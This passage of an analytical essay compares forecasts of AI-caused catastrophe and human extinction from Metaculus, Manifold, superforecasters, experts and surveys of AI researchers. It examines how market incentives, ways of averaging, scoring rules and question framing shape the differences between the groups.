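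One reply to Dickens was that extinction and a 95% fall in population are different events. By the time of the reply, the extinction question stood at 0.5% and the Ragnarök chain at 3.5%. Both can be right if a 95% fall leads to extinction about 14% of the time. The person who replied did not hold this view and was only showing that someone could. The reply is logically correct, so the questions do not flatly contradict each other. With Dickens's own community figures, though, 97.5% of near-extinctions would have to leave survivors, which is a strange thing to believe given how severe the collapse would be.

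Metaculus users have directly forecast the chance that near-extinction would lead to extinction. Their forecast was 40% when jack made his calculation and 22% in November 2025, though only 44 people contributed to the later figure. With that figure, the current forecasts are far more consistent than those Dickens found. Multiplying a 5% chance of near-extinction from any cause by 22% gives a 1.1% chance of extinction, close to the community prediction of 1%. The match could be luck, given how much the individual forecasts change, and it is only approximate because the 22% covers just the first 20 years after the population falls.

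The question by lbiii remains hard to reconcile with the rest. Its 76 forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI *alone* would leave fewer than 5,000 people, while jzima's 1,700 or so gave a 1% chance that *anything* would leave none. For one person to hold both views, they would have to believe that people would still be alive in 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000. That is possible, but it is more plausible that the two crowds differ. The question by lbiii belongs to a series about AI risk and probably attracts people who already think about the subject.

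Dickens also cites a commenter, Linch, who said that one of their comments had arguably changed the community's estimate on such a question by about 10%.

### How a Manifold price forms

Manifold users trade with mana, a play currency. They can buy it with real money and donate it to charity, but AI Impacts notes that they cannot withdraw it. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens, and a NO share pays one if it does not. Traders who think the event is likelier than the YES price implies can expect to gain by buying YES, which raises that price. Those who think it less likely can buy NO, which lowers it. The price settles when nobody cares enough to move it further.

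That resting point depends on money as well as opinion. If every trader sized their bets so as to make their balance grow as fast as possible in the long run (known as Kelly betting), the price would settle at the average belief, weighted by wealth:

price = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

where w is each trader's balance and p is their probability. Suppose four traders with 1,000 mana each believe 2%, and a fifth with 6,000 mana believes 30%. The median belief is 2%, but the price would settle at 18.8%. Real traders do not follow the formula, but the basic point survives: on Manifold a rich or enthusiastic trader counts for more, whereas Metaculus's median gives a user no extra weight for feeling strongly.

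The long wait for a payout also distorts the price. At 14%, a NO share on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 costs 86 mana per 100 mana of eventual payout. Someone certain of human survival who bought in June 2026 could earn about 16% by 2100, or 0.2% a year. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argues that traders in Manifold's extinction markets can get better returns elsewhere, so they have little reason to correct a price they think is too high. YES holders could never collect even if they were right, and the post concludes that the prices behave more like opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* likewise called markets of this kind "mana-weighted polls".

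Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction very likely, designed a market to get around the second problem. Traders bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but the market closes in 2027 without an answer and returns everyone's stake. They profit only if they sell at a better price than they paid. The price therefore forecasts what other people will pay before 2027, and it tracks the risk of extinction only as far as traders expect future opinion to track it. Around the start of 2025, his market stood at 13%, while Martin Randall's, which had the same deadline but conventional rules, stood at 5%. The difference could come from the rules or from the kind of traders who follow Yudkowsky.

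### The main markets and how thin they are

| Event | Deadline | Price | Traders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity | Before 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| AI kills more than 5% of humans in under three months | Before 2030 | 5% | 7 | March 2025 |
| Experts polled in 2100 judge the AI risk as it looked in 2023 | Before 2075 | 38% | 17 | September 2025 |
| AI brings the population below 5,000, under eight different conditions | Before 2100 | 4% to 66% | 2 | May 2026 |

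Only the first of these has enough traders to take seriously as a crowd. James Dillard's *Manifold Creator* listing, on the tracking site Accrue, shows it as his busiest market by a wide margin, ahead of one on the 2026 NBA championship with 266 traders. Other Manifold markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13% around the start of 2025, which is some evidence that the price was not a fluke. But it is suspicious that the prices barely changed with the date. Taken literally, they imply that the ninety years after 2060 add at most one percentage point of risk. It seems more likely that traders had a general sense of how worried to be about AI and paid little attention to the date in the title.

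The short-range markets have been inconsistent with each other. Extinction from any cause before 2030 has to be at least as likely as extinction from AI before 2030, yet jack noted that the any-cause market was trading below Randall's AI-only one. Anyone could have bought YES on the first and NO on the second, and in an active market such trades should quickly correct the prices. The inconsistency didn't surprise jack, who attributed it partly to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

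Manifold listed a total of 605 mana for its market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, less than the 1,000 mana it was offering each new user. Yudkowsky commented there that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so the market concerns the narrow possibility that AI kills half a billion people and leaves Manifold able to pay out. The market's 5% probability is therefore a poor guide to the risk of either catastrophe or extinction.

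The 38% needs even more care, because it is a guess by 17 people about what experts will think in 74 years' time. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any available superintelligences in 2100, asking what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. This design lets people who think the risk is high win while they are still alive, but it depends on a poll many decades away, and one of the first commenters asked what would happen if the creator were dead by then.

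With only two traders, a market's probabilities can be inconsistent with one another. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* lists its conditions in opposing pairs. The probability is 13% if deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it does not, so the overall probability must be between 5% and 13%. It is 45% if developers shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if they do not, so the overall probability must also be between 13% and 45%. Apart from rounding, only 13% fits both ranges, and it requires certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that no developer will shut down such a system before 2050.

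## The figures lined up by event and date

Metaculus users give AI extinction a probability between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Their forecast for catastrophe from any cause is higher than both groups', and their forecast for extinction from any cause matches the superforecasters'. On AI catastrophe, where they rank depends on whether the comparison uses the experts of 2022 or those of 2026. Manifold has only one busy market on an outcome that the 2022 tournament also covered, and its price is higher than the forecasts of both the superforecasters and the experts.

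The probabilities below are for 2100, except in the last row, where researchers answered without a time limit. An asterisk marks an implied probability, and an empty cell means the group has no comparable figure.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | AI researchers | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% (2022) | 20% (2022) | | 35% (Nov 2025) | |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% (2022); 2.4% (2026) | 12% (2022); 5% (2026) | | 3.99%* (2022–23); 8.8%* (2025–26) | |
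| AI near-extinction | | | | 1.9%* (2022–23); 2.6%* (2025–26) | |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% (2022) | 6% (2022) | | 1% (Nov 2025) | |
| AI extinction | 0.38% (2022) | 3% (2022) | | 2% (Oct 2025) | 14% (June 2026) |
| Extinction or disempowerment by AI | | | 5% (2023); 10% (Dec 2024) | | |

Most of these figures are medians or products of medians. The exceptions are Manifold's market price and the Metaculus figures for 2022–23, which probably come from averages weighted by forecasters' track records. For the 2022 experts, the AI rows cover only AI experts, while the any-cause rows also include experts on the other risks.

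The newer Metaculus figures come from multiplying the latest available forecasts. In June 2026, 468 forecasters put the chance that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred at 25%, down from 27% the previous October. Multiplying this by the 35% chance of any catastrophe gives an 8.75% chance of one caused by AI. In November 2025, 309 forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people at 30%, which brings the chance of a catastrophe that deadly to 2.6%. The calculation assumes that the November readings still held in June.

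### Catastrophe from any cause

Metaculus's 35% is nearly four times the superforecasters' forecast and almost double the experts'. The two sets of figures are three years apart, but news from those years is unlikely to explain a gap this large. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its new panel in 2026 about a catastrophe from any cause, the experts' median for 2100 was only 15%, even assuming rapid AI progress.

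Metaculus's forecast may already have been higher than both groups' in 2022. In an early comment under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a 2022 post by the creator of the Ragnarök questions, a reader gave the community prediction as 24%. Someone replying for Metaculus wrote that the average weighted by track record was lower than this but above 14%. The unweighted forecast was therefore slightly above the tournament experts' 20%, while the weighted one could have been above or below it.

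The definitions differ slightly, because the tournament counted deaths and Metaculus counts a net fall in population. At current birth and death rates the world's population grows by about 4% in five years, so a disaster spread over that time could kill a tenth of humanity and leave a net fall of only 6%. That would be a catastrophe in the tournament but not on Metaculus. This makes the gap harder to explain, since Metaculus users gave a higher probability to the event with the stricter definition.

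In an undated reading of Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10% during* (2018), the middle half of forecasts ran from 15% to 67%. At least three-quarters of the forecasters were above the superforecasters' median, so a few extreme forecasts don't explain the difference either. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* gives another reading, with a median of 33% and a middle half from 14% to 52%.

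Metaculus users give AI catastrophe a higher probability than superforecasters do, mostly because they think catastrophe from any cause is more likely. The superforecasters' forecasts imply that AI causes about 24% of catastrophes (2.13% out of 9.05%), almost the same as the 25% on Metaculus.

### AI catastrophe

The 3.99% Metaculus figure that Hadshar lists beside the tournament's results is the best available test of the claim about platform crowds. Both cover the same event and horizon, and their dates are at most about a year apart. The Metaculus figure lies between 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13%, and is much closer to the superforecasters'. It is an implied probability, because Metaculus asked about AI only as a share of all catastrophes.

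Whether Metaculus's 3.99% falls between the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians also depends on which participants are counted. For the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, Hadshar gives medians of 1.82% for 16 superforecasters and 3% for five AI experts, both below the Metaculus figure. Five people are far too few to overturn the main result, but the result is not very robust if dropping the other 25 AI experts can reverse it.

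In the 2026 panel, the superforecasters' figure is 2.4% and the experts' is 5%, so Metaculus's implied 8.8% is now well above both instead of between them. It would fall to 5% if Metaculus users lowered their forecast for a catastrophe of any kind from 35% to 20%, or AI's share from 25% to about 14%.

Multiplying medians could have inflated the result enough to explain the gap, since 8.8% is only 1.75 times the experts' median. The track-record-weighted figure from September 2023, 6.16%, was also above 5%, which is some evidence that Metaculus is higher, but it is nearly three years older than the panel's forecasts. Metaculus is probably above both groups, though a direct question could show otherwise.

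Most of the change since 2022 is in the experts' forecasts. Metaculus's 8.8% is still below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave. The 2026 panel's median is less than half of that 12%, probably because the institute recruited a different sort of expert. If the panel had included people like those in the tournament, Metaculus might well still be in the middle.

### Near-extinction and extinction

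Neither panel forecast near-extinction, but if a group's answers are consistent, its median for near-extinction should lie between its medians for extinction and catastrophe. For AI by 2100, that range is 0.38% to 2.13% for the 2022 superforecasters and 3% to 12% for the AI experts.

Metaculus's current 2.6% lies between those two ranges, above any consistent figure for the superforecasters and below any for the experts. The estimate of about 3 percentage points that Growiec and Prettner report would put Metaculus at the very bottom of the experts' range. The older 1.9% is inside the superforecasters' range, so it could be lower than their unstated forecast, but only if they thought that about nine in ten AI catastrophes would kill at least 95% of humanity. This seems unlikely, because they gave only an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The 1.9%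 therefore probably does belong between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts, despite the mismatch of events in Hadshar's table.

Metaculus's forecast for extinction from any cause is 1%, which equals the superforecasters' median and is a sixth of the experts'. Metaculus defines extinction slightly more narrowly, since a thousand survivors would count as extinction in the tournament but not on Metaculus. A Metaculus question with the tournament's threshold might get a forecast a little above 1%. But the Metaculus forecast was only 0.3% when Michael Dickens looked it up for *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, which would put it below both groups.

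The events match best in the AI extinction row. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the question that lbiii posted comes from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, and this is why both use the threshold of 5,000 people. The Metaculus forecast was 2% in October 2025, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

With only 76 forecasters behind the 2%, it is worth checking against Metaculus's other questions. One way is to start from AI near-extinction and multiply by the chance that extinction would follow:

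0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.22 ≈ 0.0058, or about 0.6%

The 22% is the chance of extinction within 20 years of such a collapse, whatever its cause, and the calculation assumes the same figure applies when AI is the cause. That may be too low, because a pandemic that killed 95% of people would tend to burn out, while a hostile AI system might still be there to find the survivors. But the 20 years could run past 2100, which makes the estimate slightly too high for extinction by that date.

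The other way is to start from extinction and multiply by AI's share:

0.01 × 3/5 = 0.006, or 0.6%

The three-fifths is AI's share of the 5% that Growiec and Prettner report for extinction or near-extinction. Using it here assumes AI's share is the same for extinction alone. It could be larger, since AI's share tends to grow with the severity of the event. Among the 2022 superforecasters, AI's share was 24% for catastrophe and 38% for extinction. In the track-record-weighted figures of September 2023, AI accounted for 3.39 of the 3.66 points total for the listed causes of near-extinction, or 93%. With a 93% share, the estimate would be 0.9%.

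Both estimates depend partly on the Ragnarök questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, they show that the larger Metaculus crowds' forecasts imply a figure closer to 0.6% than to 2%. Both percentages fall between the tournament groups' forecasts, but in terms of ratios, 2% is much closer to the AI experts' forecast and 0.6% is much closer to the superforecasters'.

The choice of average has a larger effect. An earlier copy of lbiii's question, with 44 forecasters, showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If every forecast counted equally, the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. The median forecaster in this group falls between the superforecasters and the AI experts, but a large minority was far more worried than the median expert.

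A market price is closer to a mean than to a median, and Manifold's 14% is below the Metaculus mean, so it is not good evidence that Manifold's users are more worried than those of Metaculus. The difference between means and medians also makes the 14% hard to compare with the tournament medians, even though they concern nearly the same event.

### Moving a forecast to another horizon

A forecast for one horizon can be turned into a forecast for another only with an assumption about when the danger comes. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. If p is the probability over 100 years, the probability over T years is then

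p(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/100)

In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding both for the 77 years to 2100 is 0.95^0.77, or 96.1%, so the risk by 2100 is 3.9%.

Tournament participants gave separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, which show how badly an assumption of constant risk can fit. The next table spreads the risk in each group's 2100 forecast evenly over 78 years and compares the result with the group's forecasts for 2030 and 2050.

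| Forecast | 2030, actual | 2030, constant risk | 2050, actual | 2050, constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.22% | 0.73% | 0.77% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 1.3% | 5% | 4.5% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 0.31% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The formula comes close to the 2050 forecasts in three of the four rows, but its 2030 figures are too high in all four, by a factor of about 400 for the superforecasters' extinction forecast. This would be expected if the forecasters thought that AI capable of such destruction did not exist yet. A constant yearly risk makes more sense for asteroid impacts, which are about as likely this year as in 2090.

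Assuming a constant yearly risk can also mislead for dates beyond 2100. In a follow-up question, the tournament organisers asked about extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% for 2100 to 3% for 2200, somewhat more than the 2.3% that a constant yearly risk from 2022 would give. The AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%, when constant risk would give 13%. They seem to have thought that humanity would either die out fairly soon after AGI arrived or be mostly safe from extinction. Metaculus users also expect the danger to come early. If an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300, their median date for the last human death is July 2046, while an even spread of risk would put it around 2160.

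Growiec and Prettner let the risk change over time. In their model, the probability of surviving until time t is

M(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

where m(s) is the risk of extinction at each moment after AI takes over the main decisions. If m never changes, this reduces to the simple formula. If the AI's goals match human interests and stay correctable, m is zero and humanity survives indefinitely, at least as far as AI is concerned. If the AI's actions have harmful side effects that build up unnoticed, m can start near zero and rise later. A forecaster who is unsure which of these worlds we are in has no reason to expect the same risk every year.

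The researchers' answers are also evidence against a constant risk. A 5% risk in every century would make disaster almost certain eventually, yet the median answer was also 5% when the question had no time limit. If the researchers expect most of the risk before 2100, the figure for 2100 should be closer to 5% than to 3.9%.

The choice makes little difference for this survey, because 3.9% and 5% are close compared with the other differences between groups. Adjusting for the time since the tournament matters even less. If the annual risk is constant, the roughly three and a half years from October 2022 to the 2026 panel would lower the AI experts' 12% only to about 11.5%. Forecasts with short horizons are harder to compare, and converting one of Manifold's prices for 2030 into a figure for 2100 would be little better than guessing.

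Some questions need an additional forecast, of when AGI will arrive, before they can go in the table. The 2% on will_aldred's question is the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If AGI is certain to arrive by 2095, this implies at least a 2% chance of extinction by 2100, but if the chance of AGI by 2095 is 50%, it supports only 1%. Hadshar's table includes a figure of 5.8% by 2070 from the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, which depends on a similar step and assumes that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from 2043 to 2100.

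### Why the researchers have a row to themselves

Each direct question in the AI Impacts surveys combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and nobody else in the table forecast that combination.

Moving the researchers into the AI extinction row requires an assumption about how much of their figure refers to literal extinction:

P(AI extinction) = P(extinction or disempowerment) × share that is extinction

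If extinction made up 60% of the researchers' 2023 median of 5%, their forecast for extinction alone would be 3%, the same as that of the tournament's AI experts. A share of 40% would give 2%, the same as Metaculus. To match the superforecasters' 0.38%, the share would have to be under 8%, or under 4% with the latest median of 10%. The surveys did not include a question about this share. It is quite possible that researchers and the AI experts agree about extinction, but researchers and superforecasters could agree only if researchers think humanity would almost always survive losing control.

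Converting the survey result into a probability of AI catastrophe requires subtracting cases in which people lose control without mass deaths and adding disasters that kill a tenth of humanity without ending human control. Suppose a researcher gives extinction 2%, loss of control without mass deaths 3%, and a catastrophe from which humanity recovers 6%. The researcher would answer 5% in the survey and 8% to a question about AI catastrophe. If the chance of a recoverable catastrophe were 1% instead, the survey answer would still be 5%, but the catastrophe answer would be 3%. The survey result therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the probability researchers would give to AI catastrophe.

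This matters for the claim about platform crowds because "experts" often means the researchers in these surveys. Metaculus's 2% for AI extinction lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the researchers' 5%. Its implied 8.8% for AI catastrophe is above that 5% but below the 10% in the next survey. Whether Metaculus falls between the two groups or above both therefore depends on which rows are compared.

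### Which comparisons deserve the most weight

Comparisons are most reliable when several groups answered the same question at the same time. Superforecasters and experts did this in the tournament in 2022 and in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026. Neither included a crowd from a forecasting platform such as Metaculus or Manifold.

The effect of assuming AGI by 2070 is best measured by comparing answers from the same people. Hadshar uses the forecasts of participants who also completed the survey after the tournament. Their median for AI extinction by 2100, before assuming AGI, was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% in the full groups. The superforecasters' rise to 1% was therefore more than fourfold, larger than a comparison with 0.38% would suggest.

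Other forecasts cover the same event but were made at different dates, and how much the date matters depends on the group. The superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe rose by only about an eighth between 2022 and 2026, while the researchers' median for extinction or disempowerment doubled from one survey round to the next. Metaculus's forecasts for AI extinction and for any catastrophe cover the same events as the tournament's but were made at different dates. The same is true of its forecast for extinction from any cause, although the threshold differs slightly. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, surveyed participants at a conference on catastrophic risks. Hadshar lists the results as 5% for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and 5% for it causing extinction. The extinction figure is not far from the AI experts' 3% fourteen years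 later, but the 2008 group apparently expected any AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone.

Comparing different events is worse, because each tournament group's answer was at least four times as high for AI catastrophe as for AI extinction. Hadshar's row for AI catastrophe includes a figure of about 14% by 2070 from Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a report on AI risk. He multiplied four probabilities (65%, 80%, 40% and 65%) to estimate the chance that AI systems seek power in ways that do, for example, more than $1 trillion of damage, which could happen without any deaths. Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe by 2120 becomes about 8% by 2100 if the risk is constant, but that is still not a forecast of extinction.

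Forecasts for the same event and date may not be fairly comparable if they summarise opinion in different ways. On lbiii's question, the mean was 19 times the median, a larger gap than any produced by changing the event or the date. Manifold's 14% should therefore get less weight than Metaculus's 2% when compared with the tournament's medians, although both concern AI extinction. Products of medians should also get somewhat less weight, which weakens the test against the 2026 panel.

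After these discounts, the strongest support for the claim is Metaculus's 2% for AI extinction, together with the 3.99% for AI catastrophe, which has a closer date but is an implied probability. The strongest evidence against it is the 35% for catastrophe from any cause. That forecast comes from a direct question and has more than five times as many forecasters as the 2%. It is also well above the experts' 20%, and a few years' difference in date is unlikely to explain the gap.

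## Why platform crowds land where they do

A crowd's median can fall between two groups' medians because the crowd includes people who think like each group. Some Metaculus users may think like superforecasters and others like the tournament's experts. If they all answer the same question, their combined median will be somewhere in the middle, even if none of them has compared the two positions.

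### The arithmetic of a mixed crowd

Call the lower group's median a and the higher group's median b. The proof takes two lines:

At least half of each group answered b or less, so at least half of the crowd did, and the crowd's median is at most b.

At least half of each group answered *a* or more, so at least half of the crowd did, and the crowd's median is at least *a*.

Suppose five superforecaster-like people give AI extinction 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 5%, and five expert-like people give it 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The group medians are 0.4% and 3%, close to those in the tournament. The middle two of all ten answers are both 1%, so the crowd's median is 1%. If the first group were four times as large, with the same spread of answers, the crowd's median would fall to 0.5%. Changing the groups' proportions cannot move the crowd's median outside the range between the two group medians.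 With more groups, the crowd's median still lies between the lowest and highest group medians. This also holds for Metaculus's recency-weighted median if each group's own median uses the same weights.

A crowd's middle position therefore isn't evidence that it has better judgement than superforecasters or experts, or even that it contains both. The Forecasting Research Institute also put its questions about existential risk to 912 college graduates. Their median was 2% for AI extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and the 2% matches the Metaculus figure of October 2025. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered what the institute had learned from its forecasters that it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

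The proof covers only medians of direct answers. The ten people in the example have a mean of 5.1%, which is above both groups' medians. A market price is closer to a mean weighted by wealth, and if the person at 30% held as much mana as the other nine combined, the price would be about 16%. A few worried traders with large balances may therefore be enough to produce Manifold's 14% for AI wiping out humanity, even if traders' beliefs are not unusual. The implied probabilities on Metaculus can also fall outside the range between the groups' medians, because they are products of medians, and such a product need not itself be the median of any set of forecasts.

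The Metaculus figure of 35% for a catastrophe from any cause is the median of direct answers from 413 forecasters, and it is well above the tournament medians of 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts. A crowd's median cannot be higher than the medians of all the groups within it, so however the 413 forecasters are divided, at least one group must have a median of 35% or more. A crowd made up only of people who forecast like the tournament's two groups could not have produced this figure.

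### Who uses the platforms

Little of the evidence about Manifold's users concerns their views on extinction. In *Survey Results Pt. 4*, posted on Manifold, plasmabloggin surveyed about 150 fellow users on philosophical puzzles, including Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a machine that has never been wrong predicts whether someone will take only a closed box or also take a visible $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million only if the machine predicted that the person would leave the $1,000. Of the respondents, 129 would take only the closed box, 13 would take both and 11 were undecided, while professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both.

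Taking one box is the usual answer in the rationalist movement, an online community centred on the website LessWrong. When asked what happens after death, nine respondents chose resurrection by a superintelligence or some other advanced technology, one more than chose heaven or hell. As plasmabloggin recognises, both results suggest that the movement has strongly influenced Manifold. This matters because the danger of AI has always been a major topic on LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. One user says in a discussion on Manifold that many of its first users came from LessWrong. Another user has the impression that at least half of the trending questions at any given time are about AI.

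These are anecdotes, and people who fill in a hobbyist's survey may be more committed to the community than the average trader. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an essay by a user with a streak of about 400 days on the site, describes Manifold as a weird form of social media and warns against treating it as the collective view of rationalists or effective altruists. Many traders came for sport or politics, though they may not be the ones who bet on extinction.

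Metaculus also has ties to people who worry about AI. One of its two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other powerful technologies. Metaculus says its moderators prioritise questions about AI and effective altruism, among others, for publication. The company advertised its first user survey in nearly three years on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in a notice in *ChristianWilliams's Shortform*. A notice there would reach many people who already use Metaculus for AI questions, but it would make the survey a poor guide to other users.

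Linch Zhang, one of the most active forecasters on Metaculus in 2020, guessed that its users had read more about existential risk than most people, but less than a typical organiser of a local effective altruism group. If he was right, their forecasts of AI risk should be higher than those of a general forecasting crowd and lower than those of people who work on the subject. The 2% for AI extinction does fall between the superforecasters' figure and the 25% that attendees at the 2026 existential security summit gave for extinction or disempowerment. But his guess was about users in general, and those who choose to answer questions about AI extinction may not be typical.

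People worried about AI probably seek out the AI questions. That would explain why the mean on lbiii's question about AI extinction is very high, and why its forecasters gave a higher figure than the larger crowd gave for extinction from any cause.

Concern about AI cannot explain the 35%, however. Metaculus users attribute only about a quarter of their catastrophe risk to AI, which leaves about 26% for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. That 26% alone is higher than the tournament experts' forecast for all causes combined. If membership explains the high forecast, the question must have attracted people who worry about catastrophe in general, not only from AI.

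Some platform forecasters may be casual users. In 2022, the Metaculus average weighted by track record was lower than the ordinary community prediction on this question. Extremising may not be the only reason, as the more accurate forecasters may also have been less worried, but that would not make them right. Habits that help with questions about next month, such as expecting things to stay roughly the same, could lead them to underestimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened before.

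### Rewards that stop at extinction

Metaculus tells users that they will score best by entering the probability they actually believe. This is true only if the site scores them whatever happens, and it cannot score anyone if humanity goes extinct.

Suppose two people forecast whether humanity will go extinct by 2030 and keep their forecasts unchanged until the question closes. One believes the chance is 10%. Under the scoring formula for yes-or-no questions, if humanity survives, she earns 84.8 points for entering 10% but 99.9 for entering the minimum of 0.1%. The other believes the chance is 1% and would gain only 1.3 points by entering the minimum. The people who are most worried therefore have the strongest incentive to enter a number lower than they believe, and if they do, the crowd's forecast will be too low.

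It is unclear how many people do this. In a comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Zhang quoted a Metaculus user who had recommended, in a remark the user called "pseudo humorous", forecasting the lowest possible probability of extinction by 2100, since nobody would be interested in the outcome if it happened. Zhang suspected that forecasters took such comments seriously, or were flippant about these questions for other reasons.

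One person replied that the strategy makes little sense even for a selfish forecaster, because the points will almost certainly be worthless in 2100. Another estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists by then, a 1% chance that the user is alive, and a 15% chance that an elderly survivor would remember the forecast and care, which together give about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh such a small chance of reward. The first person to reply accepted that the argument for cheating has some force at shorter horizons, but was reluctant to discuss it openly in case it gave people ideas.

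Zhang had other reasons for distrusting these forecasts. He wrote in 2020 that users had no incentive to do well and got terrible feedback. He also thought they were badly calibrated on existential risk and had too little practice with low probabilities. He added that his comment that had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10% (which could mean a tenth of the estimate or ten percentage points) was not very insightful by the standards of effective altruism. If one ordinary comment can do that, many forecasters cannot have had firm views of their own. He concluded that there was no strong reason to expect Metaculus to do better on these questions than a group of well-read effective altruists.

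In the thread under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Zhang also gave what he considered the best argument against his own position, which is that Metaculus publishes its numbers and exposes them to criticism, so its mistakes are easy to see, while a less open source could be making worse ones. He took this argument seriously but did not find it overwhelming. It is a good reason not to replace Metaculus with an expert's unexplained hunch, but publishing the numbers does not fix the incentives.

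On Manifold, YES buyers cannot collect if extinction happens, which discourages worried traders and lowers the price, while the poor return on NO lets an inflated price last. These two biases need not cancel out, and readers cannot tell from the price alone which is larger. Anyone can express alarm on Metaculus for free by entering 50%, but a Manifold trader who buys YES as a warning gives up whatever the mana could have earned in another market.

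Reputation can also push forecasts in either direction. A forecaster who has warned about AI for years might be embarrassed to enter 1%, while one who wants to look level-headed might avoid entering 30%. Another active Metaculus user, replying to Zhang in 2020, thought that some people who forecast low on these questions enjoyed feeling clever for having gamed the system and were not joking.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament's published long-range forecasts were unpaid, because the reciprocal scoring applied only to participants' predictions of other people's answers. In another experiment, he and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups to answer short-range questions. One group received no reward for accuracy, one was paid for being close to the truth, and one was paid for being close to superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about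 equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. Unpaid forecasts of extinction, in the tournament as well as on Metaculus, may therefore be less accurate than they could be, but the experiment does not show whether they would be too high or too low.

Scoring rules may even have affected who became a superforecaster. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, where some superforecasters earned the title, can reward people for entering a much higher probability than they believe. A few of those with the best records may have been good at maximizing their scores as well as at forecasting.

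### Percentages, odds and minimum values

The institute later asked the 912 graduates who gave AI extinction a 2% chance to answer again by completing the phrase "1 in X". It also showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median for AI extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000th of their earlier answer. Their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

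No news about AI could have caused this drop, and no argument in four months of the tournament had an effect anywhere near as large. But the institute changed two things at once, so people may have given lower answers because they were thinking in odds or because the examples drew their attention to very rare events. A follow-up suggested that the examples were responsible. When the researchers removed the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger noted that these people might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that they thought the risk was very low.

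The lower answers are not necessarily people's true beliefs. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because she knew something about how the two risks compare. Nobody has similar knowledge of how the chance of AI extinction compares with the chance of a baby becoming president.

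Percentages can mislead too. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans after the tournament, describes a more general problem. People usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. This could affect every source in this comparison, since they all work by asking people.

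Superforecasters and experts should be harder to sway than the public, because they have more practice with probabilities or have thought about these risks before. But the public's answers shifted so much that even a far smaller shift would matter. If superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the public's factor of 600,000, their 0.38% estimate for AI extinction would become about 1 in 160,000. At the time of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not run the experiment on superforecasters or experts.

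Metaculus forecasters enter a percentage on a slider, without a list of rare events for comparison, so the format resembles the one that produced the higher answers. The tournament also collected percentages, so the slider could have inflated the crowd's forecasts without changing their position relative to the other groups' forecasts. The minimum value Metaculus accepts could have changed that position, because the tournament had no limit as restrictive.

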